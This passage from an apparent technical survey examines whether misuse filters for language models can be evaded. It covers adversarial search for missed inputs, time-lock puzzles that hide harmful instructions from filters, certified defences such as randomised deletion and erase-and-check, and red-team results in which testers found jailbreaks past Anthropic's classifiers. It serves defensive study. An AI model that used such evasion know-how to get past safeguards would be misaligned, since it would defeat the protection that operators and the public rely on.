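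This limit matters less for detecting misuse. Whether a message asks for help with a weapon depends on its meaning, so a perfect detector could in principle exist. The adversary also has less freedom than someone removing a watermark. A student can hand in a different essay of the same quality, but someone who wants help with a weapon has to send a message that still asks for it.

Deception can be harder to recognise from text alone than a watermark, because a lie can be worded exactly like a true statement. A detector must then find evidence elsewhere, such as in the record of the model's actions or in its activations, where nobody has deliberately put a signal.

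## How hard it is to find an input that a filter misses

The theorems about nearby mistakes prove that a missed input exists, but an adversary still has to find it. Claim (c) depends on how much work that takes and on what queries the adversary can make. An input can exist and still be too hard to find. For example, a message encrypted with a 128-bit key has a key that decrypts it, but nobody can try all 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

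### Search when positions are independent

For strings with independent positions, the search can be efficient. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, considered a classifier that gets a share μ of random strings wrong. They proved that an efficient search can turn a larger share ρ of strings into ones that the classifier gets wrong. On average, it changes at most

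(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

of the n positions. "Efficient" here means polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length, 1/μ and 1/(1 − ρ).

The search treats the classifier as a black box, so the result holds however the classifier is built. The searcher must be able to submit any string to the classifier, learn the correct verdict on it, and draw new random strings from the distribution. Someone trying to evade a misuse classifier has part of this access. They can see whether the service blocks a message, and they usually know enough about their own request to tell what the correct verdict is.

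The factor 2/μ makes the bound weak when mistakes are uncommon. For strings of 2,500 tokens and a classifier with a 10% error rate, concentration guarantees that 99% of strings have a mistake within about 130 changes, but the efficient search may need about 2,300 changes to find one for the same share of strings. Once the error rate is below about 9%, the bound on the search exceeds the length of the text.

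Etesami and colleagues removed most of this weakness. Their search succeeds for all but a share δ of strings and makes at most a constant times √(n · ln(1/(εδ))) changes, where ε is the probability of the missed set. Up to the constant, this matches the best general guarantee of how close a missed string is. But the number of steps still grows as a power of 1/ε, so rarer misses take longer to find even though they are hardly any farther away.

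Any search that relies on yes-or-no answers will need this many questions for some detectors. Suppose a detector misses one string in two million, and the missed strings are scattered at random. Each new question then has a one in two million chance of hitting a miss, so a searcher needs about two million questions. If the missed set had probability 10⁻⁴⁰, 99% of strings would still have a miss within 415 changes, but nobody could ask enough questions to find one. For such a detector, claims (a) and (b) would hold for typical strings, but claim (c) would fail.

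A real detector's misses probably follow patterns, and a searcher who notices a pattern needs to try far fewer questions. Someone with a copy of the detector can also look for misses by examining how it works. Even without these advantages, a training run may be able to try two million questions.

Etesami and colleagues also proved that some simple kinds of search fail. Consider a string of 2,500 coin tosses with 1,300 heads, and suppose the target is any string with fewer than 1,250 heads. The nearest target is 51 flips away, but flipping 51 positions at random reaches one only about twice in 10¹⁵ attempts. For less obvious targets, a search needs exponentially many queries if it fixes them all in advance or if it queries only strings within the permitted distance. An efficient search has to use earlier answers to choose later queries, and has to query strings far from the original. A monitored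 service can record all of these queries.

The later result extends to sequences whose parts depend on each other, as they do in real text. In that version, someone replaces tokens while a text is being generated, and the generator continues from each replacement. The number of replacements is again at most proportional to √(n · ln(1/(εδ))). But every token after a replacement may change, so the finished text may not be close to the one the generator would otherwise have written.

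### Protecting a classifier with cryptography

Some tasks have nearby mistakes that no efficient adversary can find, at least if standard cryptography is secure. Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) constructed such tasks in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*.

The construction starts with any classifier that a few changes to the input can fool, and attaches a *digital signature* to each input. This is a short string that the signer produces with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Without the private key, no efficient program can sign a new input, even after seeing signatures on others. The new classifier checks the signature first. If it doesn't match the input, the classifier rejects the input as altered. Otherwise it gives the old classifier's answer.

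Someone who changes the input now also needs a new signature. An adversary with unlimited time can find one by trying every possibility, and because the signature is short, the altered input with its forged signature is still close to the original. An efficient adversary cannot forge the signature, so it cannot find this nearby mistake even though the mistake exists.

The classifier also needs the public key, which each input carries, so an adversary might try to substitute a key of their own. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the key in an error-correcting code, so that switching keys requires changing a constant fraction of the input. If an efficient adversary changes less than that, the classifier's error rate is essentially the same as on unaltered inputs.

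In a second construction, the classifier must classify every input. Efficient adversaries almost never succeed against it, but adversaries with unlimited computing power can make about half of its answers wrong, which is as bad as guessing.

These examples rule out any general theorem that nearby mistakes are easy to find. They don't contradict the results for independent positions, because a signature depends on the whole message. They also offer little direct protection against misuse. A signature proves that a text hasn't changed since a trusted person signed it, but someone who wants help with a weapon writes the message themselves.

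### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Being able to reject altered inputs helps in the signature construction, and many researchers have hoped that detecting them would be easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are nearly equivalent if we ignore computing time.

A detector in Tramèr's sense either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε on an input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. We can turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

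Suppose someone moves x by at most ε/2 and gives the result, x′, to the classifier. If the detector labels x′, the classifier outputs that label. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for it. Such an input exists because x itself is within ε/2 of x′. The input it finds is at most ε/2 from x′ and therefore at most ε from x, so the detector's label for it must be correct.

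Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that we can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently.

A version of the argument covers detectors that only flag or pass. Suppose a detector passes harmless messages as people write them, and flags every harmful message along with every version of it within 10 substitutions. If someone alters a message in up to 5 places, we can tell whether the original was harmful by running the detector on every message within 5 substitutions of the altered one. If the original was harmless, the detector passes at least one of these messages, because the original is among them. If the original was harmful, they are all within 10 substitutions of it, so the detector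 flags them all.

This classifier would be far too slow to use, because a 2,500-token message has about 3 × 10⁴⁰ strings within 5 substitutions if the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does, so even a very slow classifier with record robustness would be a surprising discovery.

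The reduction therefore lets us check ambitious claims about detectors. Suppose a detector for CIFAR-10 photographs is 90% accurate when each pixel may shift by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Then there must be a slow classifier that is 90% accurate for shifts of up to 4 levels, but the best known classifiers reached about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. Later tests completely defeated many of these detectors. For defences with proven guarantees, the best results for detectors and classifiers closely matched the reduction.

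A "don't know" answer, which Shafahi and colleagues suggested for unfamiliar images, can therefore at most double the distance at which robustness is possible. But the reduction applies only to a detector that no change up to ε can defeat. It doesn't rule out protection from a detector whose evasions exist but would take too much computation to find, as with signatures, because such a detector doesn't yield a robust classifier.

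### Filters with less computing power than the model

Three recent proofs give pessimistic results about filters without using isoperimetry. None of them shows how far a missed input is from a flagged one, or how hard it would be to find a missed input in an existing system.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to a language model. The filter must run much faster than the model. Its developers can query the model while training it, but the filter cannot access the model's internals when in use. It must also accept nearly all prompts from some source that produces many different innocent prompts.

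They proved that for any such source, there is a model and a second source whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. The second source takes about as long to run as the first, and any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish the two sources' prompts.

The proof depends on a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but takes a known amount of time to solve. In one example, the solver must square a number a billion times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number after each squaring. Someone who knows the large number's two prime factors can take a shortcut of a few thousand steps. Everyone else is believed to need all billion, and extra computers don't help. The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't and cannot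 detect that there is one.

The result extends to every polynomial-time filter if the model and the malicious user share a secret, or if the model has a public key. These versions need only ordinary cryptographic assumptions, and the shared-secret version needs none when there is a single harmful prompt.

Filters that edit prompts face a related problem. Ball and colleagues proved that if a suitable watermark survives a certain class of edits, a harmful instruction can also survive a filter that makes only those edits.

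Ball and colleagues also proved a result about filters that read the model's output, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies only when harm is hard to recognise, and in the proof an output is harmful because it contains a hidden message that no efficient program can detect. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Help with a nerve agent is presumably easier to recognise as harmful than a business plan with damaging long-term effects.

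The prompt theorem covers flag-or-pass detectors directly, but it guarantees only that some model defeats them. A developer needs a filter for one particular model, which probably wasn't built to solve hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses of this kind have become practical threats before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves used a seemingly artificial flaw to steal more than $60 million.

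The concern is reasonable even without puzzles, since a small filter may not understand something that a larger model does. The theorem doesn't apply to probes, because they read the model's activations. In the constructed model, the hidden instruction appears in the computation once the model has solved the puzzle.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Garg's and Ball's results assume that certain problems are hard, so better algorithms could undermine those results. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a widely used assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes the machine-checked proof.

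The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. It held that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A separate refutation, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives the new running time in its title. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but the number of steps can still be enormous. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is the P versus NP question, remains open.

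Ball and colleagues' assumptions survive because none of them requires exponential hardness. Anyone who can factor the large number in the repeated-squaring puzzle can solve the puzzle quickly, and factoring algorithms that beat exponential time have existed for decades. The other assumptions require only that no polynomial-time program can break the cryptography.

The refutation is a greater threat to Garg and colleagues' result, because they obtain short signatures from exponentially hard *one-way functions*. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and exponential hardness means that inverting it on k-bit inputs takes at least 2^(ck) steps for some constant c > 0. We can turn inversion into a 3-SAT problem with roughly one variable for each logical operation in the function. If the number of operations is proportional to k, the new algorithm inverts the function in 2^(o(k))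 steps, so the function cannot be exponentially hard. If the function uses about k² operations, the guarantee is only 2^(o(k²)) steps, which may be worse than trying all 2^k inputs, so the function may still be exponentially hard.

The construction also works under weaker assumptions. Signatures remain short enough if inverting the function takes 2^(k^c) steps for some c > 0, however small. If no function were that hard to invert, ordinary one-way functions would still give signatures whose length grows as, for example, n^0.1. An adversary with unlimited computing power would then have to change more of the input than before, but still only a tiny share of a long input.

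Garg and colleagues also proved that this kind of protection requires some computational hardness. If inputs are easy to generate and adversaries with unlimited computing power succeed more often than efficient ones, then some problems whose solutions are easy to check must be hard to solve on average. A proof that P equals NP would therefore eliminate the protection, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not. The refutation also doesn't affect the efficient searches, Tramèr's reduction or the two remaining proofs, which assume no hardness.

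### Rewriting prompts continuously

Instead of blocking a harmful prompt, a defence can rewrite it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that such a defence cannot have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

The proof assumes that each prompt has a harm score that varies continuously, and that a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold. It also assumes that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces.

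For a small example of the main step, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let each number be its own harm score, and set the threshold at 0.5. The defence leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe, meaning below the threshold. Because the defence is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, although 0.5 is not below the threshold. In general, the set of prompts that the defence leaves unchanged must include its boundary, while the set of safe prompts does not.

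The prompt that gets through is exactly at the threshold, so it may do no real harm. Bhatt and colleagues proved the stronger result that a whole region of prompts remains unsafe if the harm score rises beyond the boundary faster than the defence can lower it.

The theorem does not apply to a flag-or-pass detector. In the example, a defence could leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and replace everything else with 0. It would have the second and third properties because its output jumps at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues give this example, and they list discrete classifiers and systems that reject inputs among the defences their results do not cover.

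Actual prompts are discrete strings of tokens. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues proved that a defence with the second and third properties must give at least two different prompts the same result. This is hardly a problem for a filter that replaces every blocked request with the same refusal.

Their experiments also show how much continuity matters. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses across a two-dimensional map of prompts, where 66 of the 82 filled cells were unsafe. For a smooth defence, the theorem predicted that three particular cells would remain unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. A discontinuous defence that could move a prompt by up to eight cells left none unsafe. Both defences only moved points on the map, so the experiment doesn't show how well either would work on real prompts.

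### A Gödel-style argument about guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes that every finite set of guardrails has prompts that evade it. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev models guardrails as a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the statement only if it is true and the proof is valid. The theorem shows that if the policy prohibits infinitely many prompts, there is a true statement about prohibited prompts that the program can never verify.

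That statement is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a prohibited prompt and n is a large number. It means that no program of n bits or fewer can output x. Suppose the guardrails could verify such a statement for n = 1,000,000. We could then write a program that goes through all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the guardrails accept a proof. Writing down n takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program doesn't depend on n. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits prints a prompt that supposedly requires more than a million bits. This contradiction shows that the guardrails cannot verify the statement.

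This argument about the length of programs is sound, but a filter only has to decide whether x is prohibited. Suppose a policy prohibits every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and for some of them the guardrails cannot prove that no short program prints them. But a program that searches for the word catches them all. So although the theorem covers flag-or-pass detectors, it doesn't imply that any of them misses anything.

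Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, short programs can produce all the prohibited prompts, so the statement is false and the guardrails correctly do not accept it.

Vassilev also makes a more persuasive, informal argument. Vassilev argues that language is so ambiguous that people can hide a harmful request in a practically unlimited number of ways, while the guardrails consist of finitely many rules. But one rule can cover infinitely many prompts, as the rule about "bomb" does, so we have to test a set of rules to find out how much of an ambiguous language it covers.

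In a June 2026 announcement, NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, presented the proof as a reason to keep monitoring and updating AI systems after release. It acknowledged that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding new exploits. Vassilev recommends that organisations search for weaknesses before attackers do, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. Organisations could achieve this even if every filter missed something, because claim (c) would only have to be false for attackers with realistic budgets. The proof doesn't establish whether it is, because it doesn't account for an attacker's time or money.

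## Text detectors with proven resistance to edits

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a detector's verdict on a given input. If a detector flags a harmful message and has a certificate for 59 edits, it also flags every version of that message within 59 edits. All three claims are then false for that message at that distance, even if the adversary has a copy of the detector and unlimited computing power. Several detectors come with such certificates, so it isn't true that every detector must fail within a few edits of every harmful input. How many edits a certificate can cover depends mainly on what the detector is looking for.

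### Deleting most of the text and taking a vote

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, obtained certificates by *randomised deletion*. For a text of 2,500 tokens, it could work as follows:

1. Delete each token with probability 0.99, independently of the others. About 25 tokens remain, in their original order.
2. Run a classifier, trained on such fragments, on what is left.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and flag the text if the classifier flags more than half of the fragments.

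Now suppose someone substitutes d of the tokens. We can compare the original and the altered text under the same random deletions. Their fragments differ only if at least one substituted token survives. All d of them vanish with probability 0.99^d, so at most a share 1 − 0.99^d of the fragments differ. If the classifier flags 95% of the original's fragments, it must flag at least

0.95 − (1 − 0.99^d)

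of the altered text's fragments, even if every difference favours the adversary. This comes to 50.3% for d = 59 and 49.7% for d = 60. The text therefore stays flagged after any 59 substitutions. The argument makes no assumption about the classifier, which could be a neural network that is very easy to fool on its own.

Huang and colleagues proved that the same radius covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. An insertion shifts all the later tokens, which was enough to defeat the toy watermark, but the fragments don't record their tokens' original positions. The radius may be larger if the adversary can make only one kind of edit, and in this example it is 63 for insertions and 229 for deletions.

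A text of 2,500 tokens has 2^2500 possible fragments, so the detector must estimate the vote from a sample. Huang and colleagues used 4,000 fragments and a cautious estimate of the vote, which makes each certificate correct with 95% probability. If the classifier flags 3,800 fragments, or 95% of the sample, the cautious estimate is about 94.4%, and the radius drops from 59 to 58.

The drawback is that each vote depends on only about 25 tokens. Even a unanimous vote certifies resistance to at most 68 edits at this deletion rate. A higher rate would raise that limit but give the classifier fewer tokens. Its input is already little more than scattered words, since only about one fragment in five contains two tokens that were adjacent in the original.

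### Properties that one sentence can change

Twenty-five scattered tokens are more than enough to tell English from Chinese. A text written entirely in Chinese would get a nearly unanimous vote, and therefore a certificate close to the ceiling of 68.

Suppose instead that the text is a long shopping list containing one 15-token request for help with a weapon. About 86% of its fragments contain none of the request's tokens, so they look exactly like fragments of a harmless list. A classifier that flagged most of these fragments would flag the harmless list too.

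A better method could not certify this text at a radius of 59 either. Replacing the 15 tokens gives an ordinary shopping list, so any detector with a certificate for 15 or more edits would also have to flag that list. In a shorter example from Huang and colleagues, "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat", so a sentiment classifier with a certificate for a single edit must misclassify at least one of those two.

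In general, a property spread through a text can have a large certificate. If the property depends on one sentence, the certificate cannot exceed the number of edits needed to remove that sentence. A model's answers may therefore be easier to certify than the requests for them, because a request can be one line long, while a long answer full of laboratory instructions has evidence on every page.

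### Results for malware

Huang and colleagues tested randomised deletion on malware detectors that read a program as a string of bytes. On their main test set of about 13,900 Windows programs, an ordinary neural network was right 98.9% of the time. The certified version, with 99.5% of bytes deleted, was right 96.5% of the time and had a median certified radius of 137 bytes. It classified 91% of the programs correctly with a certificate for at least 128 bytes.

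They suggest that the evidence for malware may be spread out or repeated, so that a signal deleted in one place survives in another. Statistics such as byte frequencies also survive deletion well. When they deleted 99.9% of the bytes, the median radius rose to 688, but accuracy fell to 83.7%. On a second dataset, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% at a radius of only 68 bytes.

A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file. It is still useful, because many hand-written detection rules depend on fewer bytes than that. When Huang and colleagues ran an industry rule set on a sample of programs, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But attacks that changed thousands or millions of bytes, far more than the certificates cover, succeeded against many files.

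The detector had a false positive rate of 0.5% and missed about 7% of the malware before anyone altered it. That false positive rate is normal for malware detectors but far too high for finding misuse that occurs in one chat in 100,000. Certifying the whole test set at a 95% deletion rate took 65 hours of computing, compared with five minutes for the ordinary network to classify the same files.

A defender can get larger certificates for malware by accepting smaller ones for harmless files, since few people want a harmless file flagged. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed for a flag from 50% to 5%, and made the underlying classifier less likely to vote for a flag so that the false positive rate stayed at 0.5%. The median radius rose to 578 bytes for malware and fell to 10 bytes for harmless files, while the share of malware missed hardly changed. In the 2,500-token example,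 lowering the threshold to 5% would raise the radius from 59 to 229, if the adjusted classifier still flagged 95% of the harmful text's fragments.

### Successors for text and programs

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, applied randomised deletion to text, counting edits in whole words:

| Task | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median certified radius |
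|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The film reviews and spam messages are about equally long, and the deletion rate was the same for both. Yet the median spam message had proven resistance to 6 edits, the maximum possible at that rate, while the median review had proven resistance to only 2. Accuracy also fell by five percentage points on reviews but hardly at all on spam. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is more likely than spam status to depend on single words such as "not".

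*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate for longer texts, because they can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable. If the aim is to keep about 23 words, a 230-word message loses 90% of its words and a 920-word message loses 97.5%. A unanimous vote can then certify resistance to at most 6 substitutions in the shorter message and 27 in the longer one. Across four datasets, the average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy was at most two percentage points lower. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

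*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate for programs that counts changes to features rather than bytes. The detector summarises each program as 2,381 numbers, such as byte counts and header fields, and divides them into groups of about 50. It then makes 50 copies of this summary, removes a random 20% of the groups from each, adds noise to some of the rest, and takes a majority vote. One edit to a program can change many features at once, so we can't convert the certified number of feature changes into a number of edits. A changed group also remains in 80% of the copies, which is too many for random removal alone to certify the result against even one changed group.

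### Checking every way to remove added text

Someone may leave a harmful request intact and add tokens that confuse a filter. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced *erase-and-check*, a certified defence against this attack that works with any filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To protect against up to 20 tokens added at the end, it runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by erasing the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last 20. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

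If someone has added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must flag the longer prompt, whatever the added tokens are. It therefore catches at least as large a share of altered requests as the filter catches of plain ones. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the filter caught 92% of plain requests when it was the language model Llama 2, and 100% when it was DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

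Erase-and-check can certify a one-sentence request because it assumes the adversary can add tokens but not remove any. If the adversary rewords the request, the guarantee applies only if the filter also flags the new wording. The 92% and 100% figures are for requests that nobody had worded to get past these filters, so they don't measure how often rewording would work.

The cost depends heavily on where the added tokens may be. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to 20 of them added, the filter has to run:

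- 21 times if the added tokens are all at the end;
- about 1,800 times if they form one block anywhere in the prompt;
- about 7 × 10²⁰ times if they can be scattered.

Even a limit of three scattered tokens requires about 167,000 runs. Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions, including one that checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of altered requests while checking only 30% of those prompts, but it does not provide the guarantee.

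Each additional check is another chance of a false alarm. For example, erasing the last three words of "Explain how to hack together a bookshelf" leaves "Explain how to hack", which could be flagged. When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, the procedure wrongly flagged 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT, both well above the 0.38% refusal rate that limited the use of Anthropic's earlier system. Kumar and colleagues list running time as the main limitation, and note that false alarms increase as the procedure erases more tokens, especially with Llama 2.

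Suppose a filter wrongly flags one safe text in a thousand. If its errors were independent, 21 checks would produce a false alarm on about 2% of safe prompts, and 1,800 checks would do so on more than 80%. The real increase should be smaller because the shortened prompts overlap, but a filter for this procedure still needs an extremely low false positive rate.

### Newer certificates for language models

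*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* introduces DiffTextPure, which replaces random tokens in a prompt and then uses a language model to repair the text before it reaches a detector or chatbot. The proven resistance covers an average of 2.02 token substitutions, or about 6.4 tokens added at the end. At this setting, there were no false positives on MTBench, a set of ordinary chat questions.

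The proof considers the worst possible detector. If the detector flags 95% of the noisy copies of the original prompt, for example, the worst case is that these are the copies an altered prompt is least likely to produce. Finding them is a version of the *knapsack problem*, in which one chooses the best items to fit in a limited space, with the noisy copies as the items. The solution gives the lowest possible share of flagged copies for the altered prompt, and the certificate holds as long as that share stays above the threshold.

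The radius is small partly because many harmful test prompts are a single sentence, so a certificate for many substitutions would also have to cover harmless sentences. The repair step sometimes changes a prompt's meaning. In one example in the paper, it changed a request to "hack into" a network to "log into".

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to get larger certificates by filtering altered copies of the input by meaning. Their method shortens the input to its most important words, makes copies with some of these words replaced at random by similar ones, and discards copies whose meaning seems to differ from most of the others. A vote on the remaining copies decides the label.

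In their bound, the adversary can shift the vote by at most γ times the probability that a changed word survives. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and is lower when the replacements are better at undoing the adversary's changes. A value of 1 gives the usual guarantee. In our 2,500-token example, a γ of 0.5 would increase the radius from 59 to 229, but the replacements would have to work that well against every permitted change, because an adversary would look for changes they undo less well.

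Wang and colleagues' certificate also applies to the shortened input. An edit to the full message could change which words the method keeps, so a radius of three words in the shortened text doesn't guarantee that the verdict stays the same after three edits to the full message.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certified a classifier against changes to *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. The classifier reads one embedding at a time and updates a hidden state. If an adversary can shift every number in every embedding by up to δ, each step adds some uncertainty to the state and multiplies the existing uncertainty by at most a factor *a*, which depends on the classifier.

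When a is below 1, the total stays bounded however long the text is. For a = 0.9, it never exceeds ten times the uncertainty added in one step. For a = 1.1, the bound after 100 steps is about 138,000 times that amount, too large to be useful. Thapliyal therefore penalised values above 1 during training, which raised the share of examples with a certificate from 41% to 59% on a dataset of toxic comments.

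A small δ allows slight changes to every token, but replacing a single word can move its embedding much farther. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to even one edit. The proof also covers only a simple linear classifier, not the larger one that Thapliyal used to detect harmful requests.

### Why the certificates are consistent with the geometry

These certificates can look like counterexamples to the isoperimetric theorems, but the two kinds of result concern different inputs. A certificate gives a minimum depth for one particular input. Dai and Gifford's theorem gives a maximum depth for most strings in the flagged set, when every string counts equally. We can compare the certified radii with the number of substitutions that, by their theorem, is enough to take about 98% of flagged strings of the same length out of the flagged set:

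| Input | Certified radius | Enough for about 98% of flagged strings |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 2,500 tokens | 59 | 77 |
| Malware, 250,000 bytes | 137 | 752 |
| Spam, 228 words | 6 | 24 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews), 385 words | 8 | 31 |

In all four cases the certified radius is the smaller number, so the results would be compatible even if these inputs were typical members of the flagged set, which they probably aren't. At a deletion rate of 99%, a string that gets only 51% of the vote has no certificate for even one edit. If the detector flags no more than half of all strings, the theorem implies that at most 15% of flagged 2,500-token strings can have a certificate for 59 edits. A real text with evidence throughout can be among that 15%, much as watermarked text is deeper inside its detector's flagged set than most strings in that set.

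For longer texts, the certificates can reach beyond the theorem's distance. Suppose 25 remaining tokens are enough for the classifier to flag 95% of a harmful text's fragments, however long the text is. The deletion rate can then rise with the text's length, so the certified radius grows in proportion to the length, while the theorem's distance grows only with its square root. At 10,000 tokens, the certificate covers 238 substitutions and the theorem's distance is 152. At a million tokens, the figures are about 23,900 and 1,500. The two results are consistent because the theorem allows very few flagged strings to have such certificates, fewer than one in 34,000 at 10,000 tokens. Those few could still include every harmful text that anyone actually writes.

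The theorems about a classifier's nearest mistake are also compatible with certificates. In the earlier example with independent tokens, they imply that at least 99% of the caught strings are within 283 changes of a missed one. A certificate for 59 edits would mean that the missed string is at least 60 changes away.

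## Misuse classifiers in deployed language models

The misuse classifiers that guard deployed language models have no robustness certificates. Developers and outside evaluators test them by trying to evade them, and record how many attempts succeed, how long the search takes or what it costs. These figures bear mainly on claim (c), that an adversary can find an evasion. They don't support the geometric claims, because the hours spent finding an evasion don't measure how many edits it requires.

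### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of misuse classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of rules for which content to allow or block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers in every category. Software then translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should block.

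The researchers train two language models on this material. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the guarded model writes it. After each token, the second model estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on nearly all the harmful questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports contained such answers to more than six of the questions.

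Sharma and colleagues found that the testers achieved even these partial successes mostly by exploiting the grading, which gave points for expected details. The researchers believed that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. Claim (b) requires the behaviour to survive, which is doubtful for those prompts.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the messages it flagged were not rare. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested that version with automatically generated jailbreaks. Fewer than 5% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers.

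In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week. By Anthropic's own account (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the testers, because an automatic grader gave them immediate feedback on each answer, and Anthropic neither updated the classifiers nor investigated suspicious users during the week.

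### Reading the question and the answer together

Some answers can be recognised as harmful only when read with the question, so Cunningham and colleagues' successor system uses a classifier that reads both together. To save computation, a linear probe on the guarded model's activations first screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to this classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because the user never notices an escalation.

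Anthropic puts the added computing cost at roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues also had testers attack three other designs. In their results, a serious evasion is a strategy that gets at least half of an unguarded model's detail on more than five of eight weapons questions:

| System | Test queries | Serious evasions | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, recalibrated | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
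| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Recalibration alone cut the older design's refusal rate to 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new design's clearest advantage is that it costs less to run.

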